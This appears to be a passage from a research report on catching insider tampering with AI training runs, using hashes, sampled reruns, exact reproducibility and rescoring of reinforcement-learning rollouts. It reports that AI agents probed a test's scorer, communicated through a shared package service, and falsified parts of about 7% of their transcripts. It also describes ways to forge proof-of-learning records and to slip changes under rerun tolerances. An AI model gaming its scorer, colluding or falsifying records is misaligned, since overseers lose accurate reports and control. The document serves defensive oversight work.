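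Criminal law may also leave gaps. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against most insiders who subvert a model, but they know of no case that has tested it on employees who used legitimate access. Precise permissions could help, because it is easier to show that someone exceeded their access if the company had clearly limited it.

### AI agents with cluster accounts

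Developers now give AI agents accounts that can launch jobs and edit code. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that such agents meet the usual definition of an insider, since they have authorised access and can do harm with it, deliberately or by mistake. Most official insider programmes, however, refer to "a person" or to "personnel". The paper recommends that US government agencies test models in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously and be ready to revoke their access. The same advice applies to a training cluster, although the evidence on harmful behaviour by AI agents comes largely from experiments set up to provoke it.

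Agents are another reason to protect reward code in particular. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability during the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. In reinforcement learning the scorer is the reward function, so a model in training should have no account that can change it, and the machines that generate the model's answers should not be able to reach the code that grades them.

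The agents communicated through a service for downloading software packages, using only the minimal permissions needed to install software. METR understands that the service was not designed to keep its users separate. Least privilege for each account was not enough there, because the accounts could reach each other through the shared service. A company should therefore also check what accounts can do to each other through the systems they share.

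Narrow permissions are easier to set up for agents than for people, because software can create an account for one task and delete it when the task ends. Keeping accurate records is harder. If an agent works under a researcher's login, the log shows the researcher's name for both, and investigators could blame one for what the other did. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The machine that runs an agent's commands should therefore record them where the agent can't alter the record.

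Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report what agents can do on their systems, including whether they can run commands, change code or increase their own access. They expect restrictions to become less reliable once models surpass people at software engineering and hacking, because such models may find weaknesses in the controls. The second approver for changes to reward code and shared weights should therefore be a person with no part in running the agent that proposed the change.

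## Can rerunning part of a training run show that nothing was changed?

A developer can check many of the files that go into a training run without repeating any training, because those files should be identical from one job to the next. The weights that come out are new, so the direct way to check them is to repeat part of the training. Even when nothing was changed, a rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so this check can miss small changes.

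### Comparing files before each job

Before a job starts, a program can hash the container image, each installed library, each frozen model the job relies on, and the checkpoint it will resume from, then stop the job if any hash differs from the approved one. This takes little time. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking outsourced training, hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. At that speed, one such chip would take about 16 minutes to hash a checkpoint of Reflection's model with 501.3 billion weights, and many machines could share the work.

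The check fails if an insider can edit both a library and its approved hash. To prevent this, the build service can sign the list of approved hashes with a key that researchers can't use. The program that computes the hashes should also run outside the container, because altered software inside it could report the approved values.

Of the faults that Tian's former colleagues allege, hashes would most easily have exposed the altered T5 weights, because nobody at ByteDance controlled the publisher's copy. Hashes would also have exposed checkpoints altered after the job saved them. They would have exposed altered library code for shuffling data or updating weights if the check ran again after someone edited the running container.

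Hashes would not have exposed the job stoppages that Tian admits to. They also would not have revealed the change in LlamaGen's repository if the approved version already included it. A checkpoint that contained malicious code from the start would have a valid hash.

Trained weights can't be checked against an approved copy, because none exists. Banerjee and Aarne see a promising answer in training runs that an independent auditor could repeat exactly. They warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

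### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round most of the numbers in training after every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that the order in which the GPU combines the parts depends on the chip's design and on how long each thread waits for data from memory. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic on ordinary processors, gives an example in which the same operation yields 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100.

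*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the computing company Gensyn, describes further reasons a rerun can differ from the original. Some chips treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero and others don't. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different kinds of chip. An ordinary data loader changes the order of the examples when the number of machines changes, as it might after a hardware failure.

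These differences start in the last digits and grow, because each step begins from the weights the previous step produced. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this growth on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. The gap between original and repeated weights was about 0.001 when single steps were repeated from saved weights, but about 0.96 when the whole run was repeated with the same starting weights and data order. The repeated model was therefore almost as far from the original as an independently trained one.

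Standard training software has a deterministic mode that removes some of this variation. In the same test, it reduced the gap for a full rerun to about 0.57, but it slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The mode did not help with a larger classifier. Short reruns from saved checkpoints therefore take less computation than a full rerun and are more precise.

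### Rerunning a random sample

To make short reruns possible, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the code version, the settings, the random seeds and a list of the examples used in each interval. Someone outside the project later picks intervals at random. For each one, they load the checkpoint saved at its start, repeat the training with trusted software, and compare the result with the original checkpoint from its end.

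*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a way to check a training run by rerunning part of it, with hashes to confirm that the rerun uses the original data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the idea to inspections by outsiders who want to know whether a company's large training runs follow the rules.

Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer reruns 100 of them, using a tenth of the training compute. If an insider altered one interval, the sample includes it 10% of the time. If the insider altered ten, the chance of finding at least one is about

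1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The table gives the chances for other samples, assuming that a rerun always exposes an altered interval.

| Intervals altered, out of 1,000 | 20 rerun | 100 rerun | 300 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An altered optimizer that stays in place for weeks would affect hundreds of intervals, so rerunning even a small sample would almost certainly catch it. Brief tampering is much harder to catch. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered interval, the developer would have to rerun 950 of the 1,000. Brief tampering can still do lasting damage, as Shumailov and colleagues found when they attacked the data order in a single pass.

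Even the 10% sample takes a lot of compute for a large model. For the 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training that Meta described, it would occupy 16,000 GPUs for more than five days.

A developer can improve the odds of catching tampering by also rerunning intervals that look suspicious. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning sign that takes little compute, called the effective signal. It measures how far the gradients of different weights point in a consistent direction at each step. If someone reverses the sign of a share *s* of the gradients, the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its usual value. Reversing 10% cuts it to 64%, and reversing 30% cuts it to 16%. The check caught every run with at least 30% of the signs reversed, but few with 10%. An insider who controlled the training code could also record false statistics, so some of the rerun intervals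 should still be chosen at random.

A rerun needs clean software and verified inputs. If investigators start it from the same altered container, it may repeat the tampering exactly and appear to confirm the original result. A rerun of LlamaGen with the altered T5 weights would have matched the original run, so investigators have to check the hashes before the rerun.

If an insider changes the weights between two intervals, rerunning the second interval won't reveal it, because the rerun starts from the edited file and gives the expected result. Nguyen and colleagues note that a verifier should confirm that each interval starts with the weights the previous one ended with. This only requires comparing hashes, so a developer could check every boundary between intervals with very little computation and catch even a single edit, as long as an insider could not alter the recorded hashes.

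The insider also must not know in advance which intervals the developer will rerun. If the developer announces a fixed number of reruns during the run, an insider who has seen the last one knows that the rest of the run is safe to alter. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a separate random decision for each interval once its hashes are on record. With a 10% chance each time, the insider can't use one decision to predict the next. The developer could then delete most of the checkpoints for unselected intervals as the run proceeds. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of Reflection's model would take about 6,000 terabytes.

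### Tolerances and forged records

Reruns differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with the run, so a developer has to ignore differences below some limit. An insider's change could also fall below that limit. If reruns exposed only half of the altered intervals they covered, the chance of catching an insider who altered ten intervals would drop from 65% to about 40%.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show how loose a tolerance can become. They trained three kinds of small network, with at most about 500,000 weights, and reran ten 50-step stretches from each run. They set the tolerance from honest reruns, as a share of the distance the weights had moved during the stretch. For their image classifier, it ranged from 5% to 84%. Whoever faked one run computed only 35 of the 50 steps in the stretch they tested, but the run passed because its error was 58% and the tolerance was 65%.

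Between 31% and 49% of runs that were one-tenth fake passed the reruns. Every run with reversed gradients or wrong labels throughout failed, which matches the calculation for tampering that affects every interval.

Small changes could also add up. Suppose the weights move one unit in each of 1,000 intervals, and the check tolerates differences of up to 1% of that movement. If the movements from normal training had unrelated directions, they would take the model about √1000 ≈ 32 units from its start. An insider who added 0.01 units in the same direction each time would shift it by 10 units without exceeding the tolerance. Real training moves in a more consistent direction than this, so the insider's share of the total would be smaller. Investigators could look for this drift by checking whether the differences found in separate reruns point the same way, which rounding errors should not do.

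Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for a different problem, in which two parties both claim to have trained the same model. The real trainer keeps a record of checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier reruns the intervals with the largest weight changes and accepts the claim if the results match the recorded checkpoints within the tolerance. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

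Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented the first attacks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two of the known methods. A forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones, or add noise to training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses replacing examples in the record with others that produce almost the same updates, which makes the record poor evidence of what data the model was trained on. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) points to a trade-off between saving computation and verifying accurately.

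Forgers in these studies control the entire record, which an insider at a company usually doesn't. If the training job writes its record to storage that nobody can edit, and someone outside the project chooses the random seed, an insider can't invent a false history afterwards. The forgeries are a bigger problem for a regulator, who has to consider that the company itself may have forged the record.

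### Tests for the training data

Choi and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to check which data a model had been trained on. They found that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. For each interval between checkpoints, a verifier can compare the model's errors on that interval's examples with its errors on text kept out of training. If the training record is accurate, the model's advantage on those examples should jump at the checkpoint that ends the interval.

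The researchers tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published models with up to a billion. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. The tests revealed invented checkpoints and intervals where the trainer had secretly skipped some of the data.

Tests that try particular examples can't reveal data that someone secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Reruns did better. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one interval of a run on web text, the weights moved unusually far and the rerun gave a different result. But they acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals, inserted backdoors, and small edits to the weights.

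The memorisation test would also miss many changes to training code. If an insider added a term to the loss, the model would still learn from every approved example and would probably memorise each one as usual, but a rerun with the approved loss would give different weights.

Another part of the protocol is more useful against insiders. The trainer derives the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different data order. This makes it hard to choose a convenient order, which the data-order attacks require. The developer would still have to compare the logged order with the one a clean library produces from that seed. This comparison needs no GPUs, and it would have exposed the altered shuffling alleged at ByteDance.

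### Making reruns exact

If honest reruns matched exactly, the developer would not need a tolerance. Any mismatch would mean something had gone wrong, though the cause could be a faulty chip rather than tampering.

Srivastava and colleagues made reruns of small models' training match the original across different chips. They trained with 64-bit numbers and rounded intermediate results to 32 bits, which removes most differences between chips. Differences remain when two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions where needed.

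Three types of Nvidia GPU then produced identical weights, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when further training a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The method's main drawback is the size of its rounding records. For GPT-2, they took up about 20 megabytes for a step on 512 tokens. At that rate, a run on 23.8 trillion tokens, like Reflection's, would produce about 930,000 terabytes of records, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many machines for future work.

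Arun and colleagues instead wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every chip do its sums in the same order, so no rounding records are needed. RepOps made both training and text generation about 60% slower for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on a cluster. They also fixed the order in which machines combine their results and made the data order independent of the number of machines.

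Gensyn published a checkpoint of OPEN-1B for every 100 steps, and anyone can replay a step on a single GPU or an ordinary processor and check that every bit matches. This is the strongest demonstration so far that exact checking can work for a language model trained on many machines. But Reflection's model is about 300 times larger, and Gensyn has a commercial interest in such checks because it aims to connect many untrusted GPUs into a network for machine learning.

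Exact results also help investigators find where two runs diverged. Suppose a suspect run and a clean rerun end with different weights. Investigators can compare hashes at 20 points, repeat only the section where the hashes first differ, compare 20 points within it, and continue until they reach a single step. Arun and colleagues calculate that this search repeats less than 6% of the run. Comparing individual operations within that step would then point investigators to the part of the software at fault.

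The search needs a complete clean run to compare with, which few teams could afford. But an optimizer altered from the beginning would give different results within the first few steps, so a team could detect the change with a short clean rerun. If the data order also differed, the team would see that before the optimizer's first update.

Few developers are likely to accept a 60% slowdown on every run, which would add about 17 days to a four-week run. Rerunning a tenth of the intervals would bring the total computing time to 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 times that of an ordinary run, compared with 1.1 times if the same sample were checked with a tolerance.

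A company that checks its own training may avoid much of that overhead by using the same type of chip for the rerun. Srivastava and colleagues repeatedly got identical results on one type of GPU without their special rounding. Jia and colleagues did not get identical results in 2021 using the deterministic mode, so a developer would have to test its own system. The models tested were also small, and in a large cluster the order of communication between machines can also change the results.

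Cryptographic proofs, which let someone verify a calculation without repeating it, are much further from practical use. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself.

### Rescoring reinforcement learning

Exact reruns are harder in reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data. It usually picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities, so a small rounding difference can occasionally change a token and, with it, the rest of the answer. If this happened at one token in 10,000, only about 37% of 10,000-token answers would come out the same. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because nobody knows the data in advance.

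A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by storing the rollouts and rescoring them with a pinned copy of the approved reward function. If the new scores differ from those used in training, either the reward code or the scores changed. This doesn't require regenerating the rollouts or repeating the training.

Rescoring takes little compute when the checker follows fixed rules. If each answer took a tenth of a second of processor time, rescoring all of Reflection's 100 million rollouts would take about 2,800 processor-hours, or under three hours on 1,000 processor cores. The training took about 7 million chip-hours. Storing the text of the rollouts would take about 4 terabytes, less than one checkpoint of the model, if they averaged 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes per token.

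The developer could therefore rescore everything, and a change that affected a single interval would show up every time instead of 10% of the time. If altered reward code affected one answer in 10,000, even a 1% sample, or a million rollouts, would contain about 100 affected answers.

Language model graders are harder to check because they give the same answer a slightly different score each time. Suppose the score typically varies by 0.1, and an insider adds 0.01 to answers with a particular feature. Investigators who know the feature would need to rescore about 1,800 such answers to tell the increase from chance with reasonable confidence. If they don't know it, and 1% of answers have it, the average score of all answers rises by only 0.0001, and they would need to rescore about 18 million answers. Storing the grader's random seed and running the grader so that its scores can be reproduced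 exactly would avoid this problem, with an overhead closer to the 60% that Arun and colleagues measured for generating text.

Rescoring only checks that a given answer received the right score. If someone altered the stored rollouts, or if the gateway changed the model's text before passing it on, rescoring with the pinned function could still reproduce every recorded score. To catch this, the machines that generate answers should record a hash of each one immediately, and the trainer should record a hash of each answer it trains on. Comparing the two lists would also reveal missing rollouts, such as high-scoring answers that someone discarded.

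Investigators can also test whether the model could plausibly have written a stored answer. They load the checkpoint in use at the time and calculate the probability it gives each token. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process the whole text at once. Very improbable answers deserve a closer look, though an insider could choose replacements that the model might well have written.

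The code that uses the scores needs its own check. An insider could leave every score correct and reverse the advantages afterwards, or change the mask that marks which tokens the model learns from. A developer can expose this by repeating some of the weight updates from the stored rollouts and scores with a trusted copy of the training code. Repeating an update doesn't require generating answers again, but it still takes enough compute that the developer can repeat only a sample of the updates, so the chances in the table apply here.

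Rescoring also can't reveal that the reward function was already wrong when the developer pinned it. Rescoring would presumably have reproduced the faulty scores at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would also miss a wrong reference answer in a task file. A second scorer, written by another team from the same task description, would expose some of these errors, because the two scorers would disagree on particular answers that a person could then read.
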